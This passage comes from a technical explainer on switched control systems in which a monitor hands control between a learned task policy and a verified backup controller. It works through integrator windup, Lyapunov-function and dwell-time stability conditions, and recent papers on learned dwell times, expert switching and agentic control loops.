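Blending the modes doesn't guarantee that the state settles either. Branicky mixes some of each mode into the other and argues by continuity that some mixture between the diverging rule and the swapped one must keep the state on a closed loop forever. With these numbers, this happens when mode 2 supplies about 48% of the mixture where xy is negative and mode 1 supplies 48% where xy is positive. The state settles under either mixture alone. The loop requires exact proportions, since the state diverges with slightly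 less mixing and settles with slightly more.

### Jumps at the switch

The controllers in these examples have no memory, so their commands depend only on the current state. Many real controllers do have memory, and that memory can be wrong when they regain control.

Suppose a cruise controller commands an acceleration of 0.6e + 0.1I, in m/s², where e is the target speed minus the actual speed and I is the running total of e over time (the integrator). The integrator lets the controller hold the target speed on a hill, because I keeps changing until e is zero.

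A cruise controller's target is 20 m/s, but the backup holds the car at 10 m/s behind slow traffic for 5 s. The cruise controller keeps running, although its commands have no effect. The error stays at 10 m/s, so the integrator climbs from zero to 50 m, a buildup known as windup.

When the monitor hands control back, the cruise controller commands 0.6 × 10 + 0.1 × 50 = 11 m/s², and the car accelerates at its limit of 3 m/s². After 3.3 s it reaches 20 m/s, but the integrator has grown to 67 m, so the commanded acceleration still exceeds the limit. The car peaks at about 28 m/s before it slows down. That may be fast enough to trigger another takeover, during which the integrator would again accumulate error while the cruise controller isn't driving the car.

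Bumpless transfer removes the jump by making the incoming controller's first command equal to the command already in force. The backup commands zero acceleration just before the handback, so the program sets I to −60 m, which makes the cruise controller's command 0.6 × 10 + 0.1 × (−60) = 0. The car then accelerates at no more than 1.2 m/s² and approaches 20 m/s with no noticeable overshoot. Another version corrects I throughout the takeover by feeding back the difference between the cruise controller's command and the one the car carries out. This keeps the two commands close, so the monitor can switch at any time.

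A neural network with memory can have the same problem, because its memory may reflect commands that the machine never carried out. There is usually no simple formula for resetting that memory. A designer can instead limit how fast the command may change after a handback, provided that the monitor checks the limited command rather than the one the network proposed.

Some switching rules prevent jumps in the command. In *Analysis of Continuous Switching Systems*, Branicky (1993) studied an aircraft design with two controllers for the elevator, the tail surface that pitches the aircraft up or down. One follows the pilot's requested upward acceleration, and the other holds the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, at its limit. The aircraft always uses the larger command, so it changes controllers only when the two commands are equal, and the command never jumps.

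When a backup controller takes over, it should jump straight to the command it needs, unless the designer has included a smoother start in the lead time. For example, if a car's backup raised its braking from zero to 8 m/s² over 0.5 s to avoid a jolt, the car would need about 5 m more to stop from 20 m/s.

If the backup has its own integrator, whether it succeeds from a given distance and speed can depend on the integrator's value, so the recoverable set has to include that value as part of the state. The simplest fix is to reset the integrator at every takeover to the value the proof assumed.

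### Staying safe without settling

The induction argument for the recoverable set also holds for the diverging pair of modes, because it makes no assumption about how often the controllers switch. Suppose x must stay between −10 and 10. The ellipse x² + 10y² ≤ 100 lies within those limits, and mode 2 keeps any state that starts in the ellipse inside it, so every state there is recoverable with mode 2 as the backup. The monitor still switches when xy changes sign, except that once the state reaches the edge of the ellipse, the backup keeps control until x² + 10y² has fallen to 25.

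Inside the ellipse, the first rule drives the state outward from 25 back to the edge in less than 0.6 s. The backup then takes 6.9 s to return it to 25, and the cycle repeats forever. The system stays within its limit and doesn't chatter, but it never comes closer to its resting point than about 1.5. Checking that the state stays in the recoverable set would not reveal this problem.

In Mehmood and colleagues' simulated power network, the voltage kept cycling below its upper limit, which is a milder form of this behavior. Nothing diverged, but in a real network such cycling could still wear equipment or disturb whatever is connected.

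A system can also settle without staying safe. Mode 1 alone settles from (1, 0), but it reaches y = −3 on the way, which would break a limit of 2. Engineers had tested the aircraft design's stability only by extensive simulation. Branicky proved that the aircraft settles from any starting state, assuming that both controllers are linear and the pilot requests no acceleration. But in a simulated maneuver, the angle of attack peaked at 0.6092 against a limit of 0.6. The design tolerated a small excess, but a designer who needed a hard limit would have to prove separately that the system stays within it.

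Whether the lack of stability matters depends on the backup's job and on the handback rule. If only a person can re-enable the policy, the backup stays in control after a single takeover, and the machine settles if the backup can settle it on its own. This is the case for a car that brakes to a standstill and waits. The risk is greater for machines that must keep operating near a target while control passes back and forth, such as aircraft, power networks and balancing robots.

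The two controllers may not share an equilibrium, which Branicky describes as the usual case in switched systems. If the task policy drives a vehicle at 20 m/s and the backup brings it to a stop, the vehicle cannot settle at either speed while control keeps switching. For such a pair, the designer can at best require that the motion stay within acceptable bounds and that the policy eventually keep control.

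## Conditions that keep a switched system stable

The system in the last section diverged because it switched modes at the wrong moments. A designer can't plan when switches happen, because that depends on obstacles, noise and an unverified policy. A useful stability condition therefore has to hold for every switching sequence, or for a class of sequences that the monitor can enforce.

### One Lyapunov function for all modes

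Suppose a single Lyapunov function V falls at a rate of at least λ in every mode, so that V′ ≤ −λV whichever controller acts. The system then settles under any switching:

1. At every moment one of the modes is active, so V is falling at a rate of at least λ.
2. A switch changes the equations of motion but not the state. V depends only on the state, so it has the same value just before and just after the switch.
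3. V therefore never rises, and after a time t it is at most e^(−λt) times its starting value.
4. V is zero only at the resting point and grows without limit away from it, so the state must approach the resting point.

The proof never counts the switches, so it doesn't matter how many there are.

A shared Lyapunov function V often doesn't exist. The diverging pair can't have one, because V would have to keep falling while the state moved ever farther from the resting point. Liu, Della Rossa and Tanwani point out in *Converse Lyapunov Theorem for Switched Nonlinear Systems with Constrained Switching Signals* that, by converse results, a system that is uniformly stable under arbitrary switching does have a shared function. A shared function also requires every mode to settle at the same resting point when run alone, which rules out an unstable learned policy.

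Stronger damping can make a shared Lyapunov function possible. If the damping terms in the two modes were larger than 4.5 instead of 0.1, x² + y² would decrease in both.

A monitor can also make the backup's Lyapunov function a shared one by rejecting every task policy command that would raise it. In the example, with mode 2 as the backup, that function is x² + 10y². Mode 1 lowers it almost exactly where xy is positive, so the monitor would let the policy act there and use the backup elsewhere. This is the swapped rule from the last section. Its drawback is that it prevents the policy from taking any detour that briefly raises the backup's function.

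### One function per mode

When no shared function exists, each mode can have its own. The monitor's designer tracks the value of the active mode's function, here called the energy. Between switches, the energy falls at a rate of at least λ. At a switch, the state does not change, but the energy can jump because it is now computed with a different function. Let μ be the largest factor by which the energy can rise at a switch.

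Mode 1's energy is 10x² + y², and mode 2's is x² + 10y². Each decays exponentially at exactly 0.2 per second in its own mode. Mode 2's energy is ten times mode 1's on the y-axis and one tenth of it on the x-axis, so μ = 10.

If switches are rare enough, the decay between them outweighs the jumps. In 1999, Hespanha and Morse, in *Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time*, made "rare enough" precise. A switching sequence has an average dwell time τ if every interval of length T contains at most

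N₀ + T/τ

switches. The constant N₀, called the chatter bound, is the allowance for quick switches in a row. Hespanha and Morse proved that for any finite set of stable linear modes, some average dwell time guarantees exponential stability, whatever the chatter bound. The energies also give a value for it:

τ > ln(μ)/λ

The proof takes four steps:

1. Over a time T with N switches, the decay multiplies the energy by at most e^(−λT) and the jumps multiply it by at most μ^N.
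2. N is at most N₀ + T/τ, so the energy at the end is at most μ^N₀ · e^(−(λ − ln(μ)/τ)T) times the energy at the start.
3. The exponent is negative exactly when τ > ln(μ)/λ, so the energy then falls to zero.
4. Each mode's energy lies between two fixed multiples of the squared distance from the resting point, so the distance falls to zero too.

For the two example modes, the theorem requires an average of at least ln(10)/0.2 = 11.5 s between switches. Each mode circles the origin in about 2 s, so this is almost six turns.

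This condition is nearly exact, though conditions of this kind are often too cautious. Suppose the monitor switches every 11.42 s, which is 23 quarter turns, and always when the state is on the axis where the new mode's energy is ten times the old mode's. The energy then falls by a factor of 9.82 between switches and rises by a factor of 10 at each switch, so the state slowly diverges.

The chatter bound matters for safety because it limits how far the state can stray before it settles. With N₀ = 5, the monitor may switch five times within 2.5 s, which can take the state from (1, 0) to about 740 times its initial distance from the origin. The theorem still holds because the state returns if the monitor then switches slowly enough, but a real machine would have broken long before then.

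The energy method also covers jumps in the state, such as those a controller's stale memory can cause. Zhai, Hu and colleagues (2002), in *Analysis of Time-Controlled Switched Systems by Stability Preserving Mappings*, prove that a long enough fixed dwell time stabilizes linear modes even if each switch multiplies the state by a matrix. For the example, their formula again gives a dwell time of 11.5 s without jumps, and would give 18.4 s if each switch could double the state.

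For nonlinear modes, Hespanha and Morse require a single constant μ that bounds the ratio between any two modes' Lyapunov functions at every state. Some pairs of functions have no such constant. For example, the ratio of x⁴ to x² grows without limit as x grows.

### When the task policy is unstable

A learned policy may never settle, and the conditions above then fail however rarely the monitor switches. Zhai and colleagues summarize an extension showing that the system is still exponentially stable if the average dwell time is long enough and the unstable modes are active for a small enough share of the time.

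Liu and colleagues give the condition as a formula. Suppose the energy grows at a rate of at most g in the unstable modes and falls at λ or faster in the others, and that unstable modes act for a share s of the time. The system is stable if

s(1 + g/λ) + ln(μ)/(λτ) < 1

This adds up the average growth from the unstable modes, the average decay from the stable ones and the jumps. As with the number of switches, the share may briefly exceed s.

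Suppose the task policy is mode 1 with the sign of its damping reversed, so its energy grows at 0.2 per second. The backup is mode 2, whose energy still falls at 0.2 per second.

| Share of time under the task policy | Average time between switches must exceed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 14.4 s |
| 25% | 23.0 s |
| 40% | 57.6 s |
| 50% or more | No time is long enough |

At 25%, for example, the policy could act for 11 s at a time and the backup for 35 s.

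This calculation requires an energy function for the task policy and a bound on its growth, which are rarely available for a neural network. The designer can instead use the backup's function for both modes. The energy then doesn't jump at a switch, so no dwell time is needed and only the share of time spent in each mode matters. But under mode 1, the backup's function x² + 10y² can grow at up to 31 per second, even with mode 1's original damping, so the policy could act for only 0.64% of the time. This growth rate is calculated for the worst direction at every moment, whereas the function actually rises and falls as the state turns. The condition is therefore almost useless here if the designer knows only the policy's worst growth rate.

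### A minimum stay in the backup only

A dwell time that applies to every mode conflicts with safety, because requiring the system to stay in the task policy for a minimum time can prevent a necessary takeover, as in the braking car example.

Requiring a controller to stay in control for a fixed dwell time can also destroy stability. Hespanha and Morse warn that in nonlinear systems this can lead to finite escape, where the state becomes infinite in a finite time. For example, if x′ = x² and x starts at 1, x becomes infinite after one second, so a controller that produces these dynamics can't be left in control that long.

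If the takeover happens inside the recoverable set, a minimum stay in the backup creates neither problem, because the backup can then keep control forever. It only reduces performance. The question is whether requiring a minimum stay only in the backup still gives stability.

The system stays stable even if the policy runs only briefly between takeovers, provided both modes are stable and the backup runs for longer than 2·ln(μ)/λ each time. Here μ is the largest factor by which a switch can multiply the energy, and λ is the rate at which the energy decays. A takeover and the handback that follows multiply the energy by at most μ², so the backup must run twice as long as it would to offset one switch. For the example, this is 23 s. The average dwell time theorem allows these short policy runs because it limits only the average time between switches, whereas a fixed minimum dwell time for every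 mode would rule them out.

The monitor can get the same result by checking the state instead of a timer. If the backup takes over at the edge of the ellipse x² + 10y² ≤ 100, its energy takes 23 s to fall from 100 to 1. If the stable policy then regains control, the policy's energy is at most 10 and falling, so the backup's energy can never exceed 100 again. The policy therefore keeps control and the system settles.

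If the policy is unstable, a minimum stay in the backup isn't enough, because the policy could act for long enough between takeovers to undo the decay. The monitor then also needs a maximum stay in the policy. This too is compatible with safety, since it only makes some takeovers earlier. If the policy has acted for a time t, the backup must stay for longer than

(2·ln(μ) + g·t)/λ

With the unstable version of mode 1 and a maximum of 10 s, the backup has to stay in control for up to 33 s, and the policy acts for at most 23% of the time.

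Liu and colleagues define a "hybrid timer" that a monitor could use to keep this account. The timer rises by a fixed amount at every switch, rises steadily while a potentially unstable mode acts, and falls steadily while a stable mode acts. The system is stable over all switching sequences that keep the timer below a fixed limit, provided that the energies decay slightly faster and grow slightly more slowly than the timer assumes. To use the timer without blocking takeovers, the monitor would delay each handback until the timer was low enough to stay below the limit through the policy's longest turn and both switches. Liu and colleagues also prove the converse, that suitable energy functions exist whenever the size of the state obeys a bound set by the timer. In principle, then, the method covers every such system, though finding the functions for a neural network is a separate problem.

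A monitor that can evaluate the backup's Lyapunov function V doesn't need growth rates for the policy. Suppose it records V = L when it returns control to the policy. It switches to the backup when V reaches 2L, or earlier if safety requires, and returns control when V has fallen to 0.9L, which becomes the new L. In the example, each stay in the backup lasts at most 4 s. If takeovers continue, L falls by 10% per cycle and the state approaches the resting point. If they stop, V stays below 2L, but this doesn't prove that the system settles. In practice, sensor noise and disturbances limit how small L can get.

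### Learning the dwell time from data

All these rules need μ and λ, which come from a model. *Regret-Guaranteed Safe Switching* (Abbaszadeh Chekan, Etesami and Langbort, 2026) instead estimates the dwell time while the system runs. In its setting, an outside agent decides the order of the modes, and the algorithm learns the next mode only after each switch. The algorithm then decides how long to stay in the current mode and how to control it. The motivating example is a physician changing a patient's treatment, where switching before the patient has responded can be dangerous.

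Each mode is linear with unknown parameters, and comes with a fallback controller that is known to stabilize it. At the start of each stay, the algorithm does the following:

1. It estimates the mode's parameters from all the data collected in that mode, along with a region that contains the true values with high probability.
2. If it has enough data, it computes a controller from this region. Otherwise it uses the fallback controller.
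3. It computes a minimum stay from the energy functions of the current and the next mode.
4. It adds small random commands while it acts, so that the data stay informative, and updates its estimates when the stay ends.

The trigger for using the fallback is therefore a lack of data, whatever state the system is in.

Abbaszadeh Chekan and colleagues prove that each learned controller is stabilizing with high probability, and that the computed stays are long enough to keep the expected size of the state under control from one switch to the next. They also bound the regret, the extra cost compared with an algorithm that knows the parameters. Apart from logarithmic factors, the bound grows with the number of switches to the power 3/4, plus a term proportional to the number of "malignant" switches, which are switches into a mode that is more costly to control from at least some states.

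That last term matters when a monitor alternates between two controllers. Unless both modes have the same cost from every state, switching in at least one direction is malignant, so at least half of all switches are malignant and the bound grows in proportion to the number of takeovers.

The main text has no simulations to show how long the computed stays would be in practice. They could be very long, because the formula uses the slowest decay in any direction and counts the energy ratios of both modes. For the two example modes and their energies, the formula applied in continuous time would require a stay of more than 230 s instead of 11.5 s. The guarantee concerns the expected size of the state, so a single run could still break a limit. Because the algorithm can delay any switch, it doesn't suit a takeover that must happen immediately.

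### A lock on switching between controllers

*Online Switching Control as Learning with Experts* (Nakamura, Ito and Ishii, 2026) instead presents an algorithm that switches among several controllers to improve performance when costs and disturbances are unknown in advance. After each step, the algorithm receives the cost function and calculates the effect of the disturbance, so it can simulate the cost each controller would have incurred so far. It is more likely to choose controllers with low simulated costs, but switches only as often as the changing probabilities require.

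A "dwell-time filter" then keeps each chosen controller active for a minimum number of steps. Suppose that under each controller, the state's size after t steps is at most κρᵗ times its initial size, plus an allowance for disturbances. The minimum must then exceed ln(κ)/ln(1/ρ) steps, the discrete form of ln(μ)/λ.

Nakamura and colleagues prove that the state then stays bounded under any selection rule, and that the expected extra cost compared with the best single controller grows only with the square root of the number of steps, so the extra cost per step shrinks toward zero.

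Their simulations used a linear system with two state variables and four controllers, and with κ = 5.2 and ρ = 0.78 they chose a lock of seven steps. Alternating between two of the controllers at every step makes the state grow by about 18% every two steps, although each is stable alone. In 500 trials with randomly changing costs, the algorithm performed about equally well with and without the filter. In 300 more trials, the researchers used a cost sequence designed to encourage switching between those two controllers, and the costs and the state were much larger without the filter. The filter is therefore useful as a guarantee against a case that may be rare.

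The proven bound is loose. With these numbers and disturbances of size at most 0.2, it limits the state's size to 289, compared with 4.7 if one controller acts alone. Doubling the lock to 14 steps reduces the bound to 34. A designer with a hard limit on the state could not use a bound of 289, even if the state stays small in simulation.

The method assumes a known model and controllers that all stabilize the system, so it doesn't cover an unverified task policy. The filter also locks in every controller, including any used as the backup. If the policy were one of these controllers, the one-sided version would let the backup take over at any time and then lock the backup in for 14 steps, the smallest whole number above 2·ln(κ)/ln(1/ρ).

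### Delay, adaptation and AI agents

Eslami and Yu (2026), in *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems*, extend the analysis to control loops in which an AI agent may adjust a controller's parameters, choose between controllers, call external tools or change the objective. Each of these activities can slow the energy's decay. If γ is the decay rate with everything else held fixed, the average dwell time must exceed

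ln(μ)/(γ − losses)

where the losses grow with the speed of adaptation and with the total delay. In the example, γ is 0.2 per second. Suppose each second of delay costs 0.05 of that. A delay of 3 s would raise the required dwell time from 11.5 s to 46 s, and with a delay of 4 s no dwell time would be long enough.

Eslami and Yu prove this condition separately for adaptation and for delay. They also prove a combined version, in which adaptation, delay, changes of objective, controller switches and changes to the agent's workflow all use up the same decay rate. When several agents control different parts of this combined effect, no single agent can check that the total stays within the decay rate.

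Eslami and Yu tested the formula in simulation on a system with two state variables. Without delay or adaptation, it predicted that switching would be stable if the average time between switches was above 1.30 s, and the simulated boundary was about 1.2 s. The boundary moved as predicted when they added delay. The agreement is good, but the system is simple enough that every constant is known. They acknowledge that bounding these constants for a large language model may be difficult, and leave methods for this to future work. They also don't model what happens when the agent misinterprets an instruction or a scene.

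The dwell time again applies to every switch, including takeovers, so enforcing it with a timer could block a necessary takeover. Hysteresis can provably enforce it without this conflict if the designer keeps the takeover threshold where safety requires and moves only the handback threshold. The gap between the thresholds then keeps the policy in control for the minimum time.

### Reaching a goal without a timer

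In *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees*, Malaniya, Bolychev and Osinenko (2026) aim for a more modest property than stability. They assume a fallback policy that provably brings the system to a goal set and keeps it there, though not efficiently. Their method, CALF-Wrapper, combines this fallback with a policy trained by reinforcement learning. An earlier algorithm, CALF ("Critic as a Lyapunov Function"), inspired the method.

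The critic here estimates future reward, unlike the safety critics described earlier, which estimate risk. At each step, the wrapper evaluates the critic once, draws a random number and uses simple comparisons to decide which policy acts. It needs no model of the system or further training, and neither policy has to stay in control for a minimum time. The random draw lets the designer adjust the balance between performance and reaching the goal.

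Malaniya and colleagues prove that the combined system inherits the goal-reaching property under their assumptions. They also give probability bounds on how long it takes to settle and how far it strays from the goal in a given period. In four simulated environments, the wrapped policies reached the goal at the highest observable rate. The comparisons included the learned policy alone, the fallback policy alone, and policies trained with a penalty for failing to reach the goal. None of the tests used a physical machine.

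The guarantee covers only where the system ends up. Malaniya and colleagues state that the wrapper doesn't detect or prevent constraint violations. If the goal set is a destination, a car could hit an obstacle on the way without the wrapper intervening. Preventing this would require a monitor for the recoverable set that runs alongside the wrapper and can override its choice. Each override would give control to a backup that may not lead to the goal, so the goal-reaching proof would no longer apply unless the same controller served as both the wrapper's fallback and the monitor's backup.
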